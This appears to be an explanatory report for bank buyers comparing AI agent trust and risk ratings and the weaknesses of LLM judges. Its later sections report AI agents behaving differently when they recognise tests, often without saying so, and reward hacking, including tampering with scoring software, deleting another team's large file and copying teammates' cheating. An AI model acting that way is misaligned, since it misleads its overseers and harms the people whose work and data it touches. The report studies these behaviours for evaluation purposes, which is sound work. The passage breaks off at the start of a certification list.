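Zypero Intellect doesn't name the event that a low AegentScore is supposed to predict. Its listing also gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or comparison of scores with later incidents. The company may have such evidence and share it with customers, but what it has published doesn't support the comparison with FICO.

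Adjustable weights make the scores even harder to compare. Zypero Intellect advertises "comparable risk reads" but lets each customer choose the metrics and weights. Suppose an agent gets 95 for accuracy and 60 for privacy. A bank that weights accuracy at 80% and privacy at 20% will score it at 88, while a bank that reverses those weights will score it at 67. Both choices may be reasonable, but the banks can't compare their scores. Lenders usually avoid this problem by using the same credit score and setting their own cut-offs for a loan.

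*AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft internet protocol, applies the model of competing credit bureaus to AI agents. Each bureau would collect evidence in standard ways and calculate its own scores. Shared records could eventually help researchers validate agent scores, but only if the records include what went wrong as well as what the agents did.

Collecting those outcomes would be difficult. If ten sessions in 100,000 were bad, a random check of 1,000 would miss all ten about 90% of the time. As with Mnemom's grades, the evidence would have to come from outside the monitor, for example from upheld complaints and reversed payments. It would also need regular updating, since the relationship between scores and losses may change when the model does.

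If AegentScore misses a serious problem, the bank may have to compensate customers, and if it raises too many false alarms, the bank pays people to investigate them. The bank can reduce both risks by testing the product on old records before buying it. It could give Zypero Intellect last year's sessions, without the records of complaints and losses that followed, and ask for a score for each week. It could then count how often the score fell before a known incident and how often it fell when nothing had gone wrong.

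## Collibra's trust score and the use of models as judges

Unlike Zypero Intellect, Collibra publishes how it calculates its score, so a buyer can see how much each kind of evidence counts. According to the product's manual, monitoring results supply at most one of the four parts of the score for one version of an agent, and the other three come from records that the customer keeps. Collibra's announcement, however, described the score as the product of LLM judges' verdicts, "rather than relying on documentation or one-off assessments".

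### How Collibra calculates the score

The manual page Collibra's *AI trust score* lists the four factors, each with its own score from 0 to 100:

- **Documentation.** A version gets 100 if it has an owner, a description and a link to a registered use. Two of these earn 60, and one earns 40.
- **Lifecycle progress.** The score rises as staff move the agent through the customer's approval stages. The second of four stages earns 50.
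- **Data integrity.** The customer gets 100 for linking the agent to its data and recording whether the data are personal, and 60 for doing only one of these.
- **Operational health.** This is the percentage of monitoring checks that the agent passed over the last seven days.

If $F_i$ is the score for each factor and $w_i$ its weight, the total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i F_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, an agent that had perfect records but failed every monitoring check would score (100 + 100 + 100 + 0)/4 = 75. If the bank then switched monitoring off, Collibra would leave out the fourth factor and the score would rise to 100. An unmonitored agent can therefore outscore one that the bank has watched fail, though there is a case for leaving the factor out, since a missing measurement isn't a failure. Collibra's dashboard does count the agents that lack sufficient evaluations, and a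 buyer should read that count before the scores.

Collibra's announcement gives 27 out of 100 as an example of a score showing that trust has eroded. If the factors are weighted equally, even an agent that behaved as badly as possible could score 27 only if its three record-keeping factors averaged 36 or less.

The parent agent has a separate score, which includes the average of its versions' scores. According to the factors page, the failing version with 75 points would leave its parent with about 94. Collibra's *Interpreting and improving the AI trust score of an asset* also applies operational health directly to the parent, which would lower the parent's score to 75. The bank would have to ask which page is right.

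The monitoring checks themselves differ between the platforms on which customers build their agents, as Collibra's *AI monitoring for AI agents* explains:

| Platform | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Databricks | An LLM judge approves the interaction |
| Azure AI Foundry | The agent passes a check in Azure's continuous evaluation |
| Amazon Bedrock | The request runs without an error |
| Gemini Enterprise | The request completes successfully |
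| Snowflake Cortex | A metric gives 0.8 or more out of 1 in a test run; live work doesn't count |

An agent that refunds the wrong customer without causing a software error would pass on Bedrock and Gemini. Collibra acknowledges in the manual that the Gemini figure doesn't show whether a response met a quality standard. An 85 on Gemini and an 85 on Databricks are based on different evidence, although Collibra promises "one consistent view of trust" in its announcement, on the grounds that every agent is on the same scale.

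On Databricks, all versions of an agent also share the same monitoring results. If the bank replaces the model on Monday, Tuesday's pass rate still comes mostly from verdicts on the old version. To find out whether the new version is safe, a buyer would have to wait a week or look at the daily results.

### What Trust3 discloses

Trust3 AI, formerly Privacera, announced a competing product, Trustscore, in April 2026. According to the press release in TechIntelPro's *Trust3 AI Launches Trustscore for AI Agent Risk Rating* (2026), the score measures security, safety, compliance and accountability. The release gives no formula, weights or tests, and Trust3 AI (2026) calls the score "proprietary".

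The April release promises regulators evidence "from actual system activity, not manually completed forms". A later release, published in MarTech Series as *Trust3 AI Integrates with Databricks Agent Bricks to Give Enterprises Full Control*, partly contradicts this, because it shows that the score also depends on forms staff fill in. The score runs from 1.0 to 10.0. It falls when policy violations go unresolved, the software detects an unapproved model, an agent has no owner or its documentation is incomplete. It recovers when staff "complete required fields".

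An agent that scores 7.75 or more has "High" trust, and one that scores below 4.15 has "Critical" gaps. Neither release mentions any incidents against which Trust3 checked these cut-offs, although their two decimal places suggest that somebody fitted them to data.

The record-keeping is still worth paying for. Trust3 describes a financial institution whose audit found that its 300 or more agents had been storing customers' Social Security numbers without access controls or assigned owners. A tool that finds such agents and names someone responsible for them deals with a real risk, but it doesn't measure whether the agents give correct answers.

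### When the buyer sets the weights

Both scores avoid the conflict of interest in a developer's certificate. The bank buys them for its own agents, so it has no sale to win with an inflated score and will pay for any wrongful refunds. It also knows its own rules, so it can write more relevant tests than an outside rater could.

Inside the bank, though, the people who want an agent approved may influence how strictly the software scores it. According to Collibra's *Edit the AI Trust Score settings*, an administrator can choose the weights, exclude a factor by entering 0, and decide which scores appear in red, orange or green. Suppose an agent has perfect records and a pass rate of 60%. With equal weights, it scores 90. The score falls to 80 if operational health has three times the weight of each other factor, and rises to 100 if operational health has no weight.

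Collibra warns customers against moving agents through approval stages early just to inflate the score. The warning may not stop a team with a launch date, because filling in a description takes five minutes and fixing the agent could take a month. The bank could reduce the temptation by having someone outside the team set the weights and thresholds before the first results arrive.

The choice of settings matters more when a company shows its score to outsiders. Trust3 offers its number to compliance teams to "defend during regulatory review", and a supplier could show its Collibra score to the bank. In either case, the party presenting the score has an interest in the result and may have chosen the tests or thresholds. The bank should ask a supplier for the judges' pass rate as a separate figure, the number of interactions behind it and the judges' instructions.

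### How a model grades an agent

Judging starts with a rubric, the written standard for a good answer. The rubric for the bank's refund agent might require the agent to check the transaction before promising a refund. Software then sends the judging model a prompt containing the rubric, the customer's request and the agent's reply, sometimes with the trace or a correct answer for comparison. The judge returns a grade, such as "pass" or 0.7, and the software combines the grades from many interactions.

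Choices at every step can change the result. In *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, Helmer, Stein and colleagues describe one family of methods in which the judge first lists the claims in an answer and then decides which are correct. An answer with six correct claims out of eight would get 0.75. If the two wrong claims concern the customer's balance, the same answer might get zero under a rubric about financial accuracy.

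A threshold can exaggerate small differences. Under the 0.8 rule that Collibra applies to Snowflake, an agent that scores 0.79 on every test has a pass rate of 0%, and one that scores 0.80 on every test has a pass rate of 100%.

The judge may also need to know the right answer. Databricks' judge for whether an agent made the correct tool calls needs a reference answer, though its judge for redundant calls doesn't. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that judges agreed with human experts much less often on questions the judges couldn't answer correctly themselves, and that a reference answer written by a person helped. A bank that uses a judge without reference answers on difficult refund cases is therefore relying on it where it is least reliable.

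Features unrelated to quality can also sway judges. The best-known measurements date from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. But when they showed it two deliberately similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded 23 answers with reworded repetition, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Today's models may do much better than either.

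More recent evidence shows that some judges favor models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared nine judges' scores with human ratings on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave systematically higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. A bank that uses one company's model for both the agent and the judge should expect some of this bias.

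Repeating a judgement may also change the result. Helmer and colleagues describe judge-based metrics as effective and easy to adapt, but weak on consistency and reproducibility and very sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt. According to Collibra's manual, judges sometimes return an ambiguous answer instead of a verdict. Collibra counts these cases against the agent, while Databricks excludes them. With 90 passes, two failures and eight ambiguous answers, Collibra shows 90% and Databricks about 98%.

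### How judge errors move a score

An agent truly fails 10% of its tasks. Its judge wrongly passes 20% of the failures and wrongly fails 5% of the successes. In 1,000 tasks, the judge catches 80 of the 100 failures and adds 45 false ones from the 900 successes, so it reports 125 failures, or 12.5%. In general, if $f$ is the true failure rate, $m$ the share of failures the judge misses and $a$ the share of successes it wrongly fails, the reported rate is

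$$r = (1-m)f + a(1-f)$$

Using more tasks would make the reported rate more precise, but it would still center on 12.5%, which is wrong. With 100 tasks, the rate would typically vary by chance by about 3.3 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 tasks by about 0.3.

The same judge brings good and bad agents closer together:

| True failure rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
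| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 27.5% |

The agent with a 2% failure rate is 15 times safer than the one with a 30% rate but looks only about four times safer. A limit of 5% reported failures would exclude nearly every agent, including excellent ones.

An overall accuracy figure can hide all this. The judge in the example is right on 93.5% of tasks, but a judge that passed everything would be right on 90%. Databricks therefore also checks its judges against human labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is 0 for the judge that passes everything and about 0.68 for the judge in the example.

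If the bank knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

$$f = \frac{r-a}{1-m-a} = \frac{0.125-0.05}{0.75} = 0.10$$

To find those rates, people have to grade a sample of tasks, and a random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 failures. If the judge missed four of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The bank would get a better estimate by adding known failures from its complaints files.

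The people have to look carefully too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs in which an automated grader had marked Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, as cheating. The author at first blamed bugs in the grader, but then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. The grader had been right, and a hurried human label would have counted its verdict as an error.

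The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took similar care with a language model that it used to monitor its tests for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. It presented the results as lower bounds because the monitor could still miss cases. Results like these can safely be called lower bounds only when false alarms are rare. In the example above, the judge misses a fifth of all failures, but its false alarms still push the number of failures it reports above the true number.

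The judge's error rates may also change without warning. If its supplier updates it and the share of successes it wrongly fails rises from 5% to 10%, reported failures rise from 12.5% to 17%. A drift monitor would show the agent getting worse, even though only the judge had changed. The bank can detect such a change by rerunning the judge every week on a fixed set of graded answers.

The original error, which overstates failures by 2.5 percentage points, lowers Collibra's total score by only about 0.6 points if the four weights are equal, because the judges' verdicts make up a quarter of the total.

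### Comparing the answer with the tools

AgentTrust, an open-source project from the software company Red Hat, examines an agent's tool calls as well as its replies. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes how it works, using a weather agent as an example.

AgentTrust reads the agent's card, which lists looking up current weather as the agent's job. It then generates three kinds of test question: some within that job, some plainly outside it (such as a request to schedule a meeting), and some closely related to it (such as how much snow Boston got last winter). An LLM judge grades each reply from 0 to 1. The software also records which tools the agent called, and a judge decides whether each one fits a skill on the card.

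An agent can give a good reply and still lose points for the tools it called or failed to call. If it refuses to schedule a meeting but has already called a tool that isn't on its card, its trust score falls to zero. Using a declared tool for a request outside the agent's scope halves the score for that question. If the agent answers a question about today's weather in Tokyo without calling its weather tool, it scores zero for that answer, because it must have relied on what its model learned in training.

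This is much better evidence than text alone, but it depends on access to the agent's internal records, which a bank may not get from a supplier. It also shares a weakness with Mnemom's rating, because an agent with a permissive card has fewer ways to break it. Red Hat points out that the judge and the agent may have the same blind spots, that the method covers only single exchanges, and that agents with dozens of tools are harder to test.

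Like the cap in *AgentAudit*, setting the whole score to zero stops good results from hiding a serious breach. But the result then depends heavily on the length of the test. Suppose an agent calls an undeclared tool on 1% of questions and otherwise gets full marks:

| Questions asked | Chance that the whole score is zero | Expected score if averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 99 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 |
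| 500 | 99% | 99 |

A developer can improve the agent's chances under zeroing by asking for a shorter test. If the results are averaged, the bank sees 99 and may never learn of the breaches. Neither score is much use without the number of breaches and questions, such as "one undeclared call in 100 questions". Even if a test of 100 questions found no breaches, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

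Setting the score to zero also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If an agent uses ten tools, all declared, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one as undeclared, the agent has an 18% chance of getting zero. A person should therefore check the flagged tool calls before the score is set to zero, which takes little time because there will usually be only one or two. The penalty makes most sense for tools that can do serious damage. A bank would want to know about a single unauthorised payment, but one undeclared use of a calculator is little reason to disregard the agent's other results.

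### When the agent recognises a test

A weather agent that suddenly gets a request to schedule a meeting might work out that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it can lead a model to behave differently from how it would with a real customer. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure comes from research that AISI published on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

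Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, which looked at the model's internal workings as well as its words, come closer to measuring whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic barely estimated how far those choices changed the results, or whether they made the model look better or worse.

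A rater also cannot assume that a model's output will reveal when it suspects a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

An agent can look safer than it is when it knows it is being tested. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one coding test. With a line at the top identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment. A rater who subtracted the cheating rate from 100 would give Fable 5.2 a score of 66 without the line and 93 with it.

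Tests can also make agents look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. An agent may fail a safety test because it has guessed that the test is about finishing the job no matter what.

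The size and direction of the error depend on the model and the test, so a rater can't correct a score from staged tests by deducting a few points for awareness. Rankings can also change. In the coding test, Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by 23 percentage points without the extra line and by 46 with it, and a third model that reacted differently could have moved above or below either of them.

AgentTrust's score and Collibra's pass rate for Snowflake both depend entirely on staged questions. Judges that grade live work on Databricks largely avoid the problem, but a rare and dangerous request may take months to arrive. A bank could use both methods by building tests from its own past cases, grading them with the same judge and rubric as its live sessions, and comparing the pass rates for similar requests. If the agent passes 98% of staged refund cases and 90% of live ones, the bank should use the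 lower figure when deciding how much the agent may refund without approval.

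## Adversa's AIRQ, the ERC-8004 registries and other ratings made from outside

A bank that hasn't chosen an agent yet has no live sessions to grade, so a product like Collibra's can't help it draw up a shortlist. The bank can instead look at ratings that outsiders publish. Some of these raters read public documents, others collect feedback from users, and a few run their own tests. Developers neither commission nor pay for the ratings, which removes the main conflict of interest in a certificate, but most of the raters have something else to sell.

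### What AIRQ counts as evidence

The security company Adversa AI published its AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) in June 2026. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, rate 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to voice agents. Each agent gets three scores, under rules set out in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*:

| Score | Range | Components |
|---|---|---|
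| Attack surface: how easily an attacker can take control | 1–10 | Ten factors, such as outside data, memory and tools, with extra points for published vulnerabilities and demonstrated attacks |
| Blast radius: how much damage a hijacked agent could do | 1–10 | Code execution and network access (20% each); files, credentials, autonomous actions and deployment rights (15% each) |
| Defence | 0–15 | Input filtering, isolation, approval of actions, output filtering and monitoring (up to 3 points each) |

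A chain of AI systems collects the documents, builds a profile of each agent and calculates the scores. People review whatever the software flags and approve the final list. They take evidence of attacks from published research and don't attack the agents.

The rules limit how many points a defence can earn from the developer's own claims. A defence can earn 3 points only with public evidence, such as published research or inspectable code. The developer's technical documentation earns at most 2 points, and an inference from the agent's design at most 1. Even so, Neelou and colleagues found public evidence for only 17% of the defence points they awarded. The rest are based on developers' documents or on inference, so a high defence score may show only that a developer describes its controls in detail.

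Published attacks raise the attack-surface score, but a lack of them doesn't lower it. An agent that nobody has studied can therefore look safer than a similar one that many researchers have attacked. Neelou and colleagues warn buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe".

The scores also describe each product's default settings. Neelou and colleagues found that a platform's score can differ by a few points depending on how the customer sets it up, and advise buyers to rate both versions. This matters to the bank, which would probably build its refund agent on such a platform and choose the permissions itself. The rubrics are public, so the bank can use them as a questionnaire for its own version.

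### A score that rises with the possible damage

Adversa AI combines attack surface ($A$), blast radius ($B$) and defence ($D$) into one number:

$$\text{AIRQ} = B \times \frac{AD/7 + 5}{A + 5}$$

When defence is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals the blast radius. Stronger defence raises the score. Higher scores are better, but the formula also multiplies by the blast radius, so an agent that can do more damage gets a better score.

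Adversa AI intends this. It describes the score as the amount of "AI Risk Appetite" that an agent supports, and it deliberately marks down agents with little capability even when they are well defended. That could be a reasonable measure of how much useful power a company can safely adopt. However, Adversa AI also recommends reading a score of 6 or more as "Minimal Risk" and a score below 3 as "Critical Risk". Two invented agents show what happens:

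| Agent | Attack surface | Blast radius | Defence | AIRQ score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and heavily defended | 4.8 | 2 | 12 | 2.70 | Critical Risk |
| Powerful and adequately defended | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8.00 | Minimal Risk |

On Adversa AI's separate scale for blast radius, 8 counts as critical. Even with the best possible defences, the narrow agent would be rated "High Risk", because its blast radius of 2 limits its score to about 3.5.

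The bank could even improve its score by removing a safeguard. Suppose its refund agent can contact only certain domains, has access to some credentials and needs approval before it acts. Each of these scores 2 out of 4 for blast radius, while code, files and deployment each score 0, so the agent's blast radius is 2.5. Its attack surface is 4.8, the minimum for any agent that reads untrusted material, has access to private data and can send information out. (Neelou and colleagues found this combination in 98% of the agents.) With a defence score of 9, the agent gets 2.85, or "Critical Risk".

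If the bank then makes the agent fully autonomous, the blast radius rises to 3.25. If the approval step had earned 2 points, defence falls to 7. The AIRQ score rises to 3.25, and the label improves to "High Risk". A bank should therefore compare the three components, which do move in the right direction, and ignore the combined score and its labels.

Some of the report's findings also follow partly from its definitions. Neelou and colleagues write that tool execution explains 76% of the variance in blast radius, but blast radius is largely a list of things that agents do with tools. More informatively, they found almost no correlation between a company's compliance certificates and its agent's defences, except in monitoring, where a certificate counts as evidence. This is a good reason not to treat a certificate for the company as a test of the agent, but the defence scores are rough, and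 errors in them would also weaken any correlation.

Adversa AI announced AIRQ as the first independent security rating for AI agents. The rating doesn't depend on fees from developers, but Adversa AI sells security for agents and stands to gain if buyers find agents alarming. The contributors include people from Cisco and CrowdStrike, which also sell security, and from the US standards agency NIST. Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* invites developers to use the score to demonstrate their security. A developer with a poor score can lose sales to a competitor with better documentation. The company deserves credit for publishing its formula, which lets readers find problems like the one above.

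The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), which came out in the same week as AIRQ, bases its scores for models and agents on structured attacks rather than documents. Such tests cost more, but they can show whether a defence that a developer describes blocks attacks.

### Cybernews and the weight of public reviews

The news site Cybernews rates AI companies instead of individual agents. It used public sources to score 500 firms in 36 countries from 0 to 100, according to ContentGrip's *Cybernews ranks 500 AI firms on trust, exposing gaps in data disclosure*. Public reviews make up 35% of the score and security 20%.

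The security part has three checks: whether the company pays outsiders who report flaws, holds one of two common security certificates, and has a trust page. A company that fails all three can still reach 75 points, enough to count as one of the "AI Trustworthiness Leaders of 2026", if it averages about 94 on everything else.

Public reviews may be a good measure of whether customers like a product, but customers can't see most security failures. They may also like behaviour that harms the buyer. An agent that granted every refund request would probably get excellent reviews from the bank's customers.

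Cybernews provides better evidence about disclosure. It found that 63% of the companies don't clearly state whether they train models on users' data, which the bank can address by asking for a written answer. ContentGrip also notes that two of the four members of the ranking's advisory board work for Mediatech, which owns Cybernews.

### Feedback when identities cost almost nothing

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording information about agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. *AI Agent Trust Scores*, a guide from RNWY, which publishes its own scores, says that engineers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard and that it has been in use on the main network since January 2026. The standard provides separate registries for agents, ratings and independent checks. Anyone can post a numerical rating with an optional review. The standard sets no formula for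 combining ratings, so competing services can calculate different scores from the same ones.

Anyone can also check the arithmetic, which isn't possible with a secret formula. But the public record doesn't show who is behind a rating, and a new blockchain address costs almost nothing. Suppose an agent has 40 honest ratings that average 60 out of 100. If its owner creates 120 addresses and posts a rating of 100 from each, the average rises to 90.

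An owner can also abandon a bad record by starting again under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem of cheap pseudonyms in 2001. When anyone can discard a bad reputation this way, people have good reason to distrust every newcomer, so honest newcomers have to prove themselves first. Charging for a new identity reduces the problem but also keeps out some honest people who can't afford the fee.

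Better formulas can't fully solve the problem of fake ratings either. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman examined scores that depend only on the pattern of ratings and treat every identity alike. An attacker can copy the whole network with fake identities and take the place of its most trusted member in the copy. A formula that uses only the pattern can't tell the copy from the original.

A score can resist this attack if it counts only ratings connected to a party that the reader already trusts. The bank could choose other banks it knows as the trusted parties, for example, though they may have rated few agents.

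RNWY describes two well-known methods for blockchain ratings. EigenTrust gives more weight to raters with good reputations, which helps only if fake raters can't build reputations by praising one another. MeritRank assumes that some raters will be fake and limits how much they can gain.

RNWY's own service displays the age of each rater's address. In its example, an agent has feedback from 99 addresses that were all created on the same day, which should make a buyer suspicious. The method is good at exposing hurried fraud, but an attacker can create addresses today and use them in two years, so RNWY overstates its case when it calls time "the uncheatable defense". Until somebody has looked for such patterns, the number of ratings is weak evidence of how many independent people have used an agent.

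ERC-8004 also supports staking, in which a participant deposits money and loses it if a check finds misconduct. Suppose a registry required a $50 deposit from every rater. The owner with 120 fake addresses would need $6,000, but would get it back if nobody exposed the fraud. At 6% annual interest, tying up the money for a month would cost only $30. With a 20% chance of losing the deposits, the expected loss would be $1,200. The deposit therefore deters fraud only if somebody is likely to detect it.

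Under ERC-8004, the checkers who put down deposits run the agent's task again. This can work well for a calculation with one right answer. It would be much harder to apply to a disputed refund, because two honest reviewers may disagree and the same model may answer differently the second time.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan, another AI security company, runs its own tests and so depends much less on developers' documents or strangers' ratings. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, which is known as reward hacking. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheats for each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares.

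Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring software and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The results for 20 models include:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
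|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large gaps are good evidence that the models differ, at least on these tasks. Small gaps may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The table also shows why a rating for a whole company can mislead. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon.

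An average over scenarios can hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a cheating rate of only 4%, which could mislead a buyer whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check for this. It keeps the test items private to prevent developers from training on them, but this also makes it harder for the bank to judge how closely the scenarios resemble its own work.

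The rates describe models under Gray Swan's conditions, and the bank's instructions could change them considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. Strict rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, so the bank can't assume that a stern instruction will help.

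Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for an agent tested alone is therefore weak evidence about a team of agents that share their work.

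The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests a wider use for the results. Faisal cites some support for this from Anthropic research, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But the research doesn't show that a model with a rate of 4% will make fewer wrongful payments than one with a rate of 8%.

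Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess and shouldn't depend on them financially. To apply that standard, the bank would have to know how much of Gray Swan's income comes from developers.

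Gray Swan also gets evidence from its public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for people who break the leading models' safeguards. The prizes give outsiders a reason to look for failures that a developer might prefer not to find.

### Why independent ratings disagree

Investors have faced a similar variety of ratings for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters and found an average correlation of about 0.54, far lower than the correlation between credit ratings. Just over half of the disagreement came from measurement (how the raters assess what they include), most of the rest from scope (what they include), and little from weights (how much each part counts).

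The same method works for agents. Suppose a rater gives an agent 70 for security, 80 for privacy and 95 for reviews, with weights of 20%, 40% and 40%. A competitor ignores reviews and weights security and privacy equally. It also gives the agent only 40 for security, because it attacked the agent instead of reading about its defences. The scores are 84 and 60, and the difference breaks down as follows:

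| Change to the higher score | New score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out reviews (scope) | 76.7 | 7.3 |
| Weight security and privacy equally (weights) | 75.0 | 1.7 |
| Use the attack results for security (measurement) | 60.0 | 15.0 |

Making the changes in a different order would alter the split somewhat. The bank can deal with the first two differences by deciding what it cares about and how much. But if both raters meant to measure how well the same version of the agent resists attacks, 70 and 40 can't both be right, and the bank has to examine the evidence.

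Google's Gemini has received very different ratings because each assessment covered something different. Cybernews, which looked at published policies and reviews, ranked Gemini first of 500. Gray Swan tested two kinds of behaviour in different models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in one test, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in the other, which used hidden malicious instructions.

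A second security company, PromptArmor, partly agrees with Gray Swan about resistance to hidden instructions. Its *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is true, the model is hard to attack, but a perfect score on an easier test would have shown only that the test's attacks were too weak.

Measurement causes larger problems in research on cheating. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. In the new study, 37.1% of successes involved cheating. The models, the test conditions and the method of counting may each explain part of the increase. Models in that study passed 41.5% of tasks and solved 26.1% honestly, so dishonest passes made up 15.4% of all attempts. The same result could therefore be reported as 15% of attempts or 37%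 of successes.

Raters also have to detect the cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) argues that both people and LLM judges can be unreliable at this. The benchmark plants loopholes in tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. This should make the count of cheating more reliable, although it covers only the planted loopholes.

Even the word "cheating" covers different things. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports and classifies only 6.0% as reward hacking and 17.2% as destructive actions. Gray Swan's example of the deleted file could easily belong in the second category, so a buyer who compared the two sources by label alone would be comparing different behaviour.

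Two surveys of public documents seem to disagree about business agents. The AI Agent Index found more gaps in safety information for workflow agents than for chat products, whereas AIRQ, by Neelou and colleagues, places business process agents among the best defended. The surveys didn't cover identical groups of agents, but the results probably differ mainly because the surveys measured different things. The Index looked for information such as safety tests and known incidents, while AIRQ gives points for approval steps and access controls that business agents inherit from the software around them. The bank's supplier could therefore get a good defence score from AIRQ without having published any safety tests.

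## AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the AIUC-1 standard, certifies agents that meet it and arranges insurance for them. Its founders argue that the insurance gives the company a financial reason to be strict. By contrast, if one of Gray Swan's or Adversa AI's ratings is wrong, the rater may lose some reputation but doesn't have to compensate the bank.

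AIUC launched on 23 July 2025 with a $15 million seed round, as Goldman reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025). Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led the round, and a co-founder of Anthropic also invested. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been an early employee of Anthropic. His co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, had worked on insurance at McKinsey and helped to run METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Neely reported in *AIUC $40m* (2026) that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

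### How an agent gets its certificate

AIUC-1 has about 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. AIUC reviews it every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision that clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. The second-quarter update covered agents' permissions, outside suppliers and the security of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, according to *AIUC-1*, an entry in an online wiki. AIUC has probably revised the standard since, so a buyer needs to know which version an agent met.

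*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the steps to certification, which usually take four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited.

1. The developer and the assessors agree which agent to assess.
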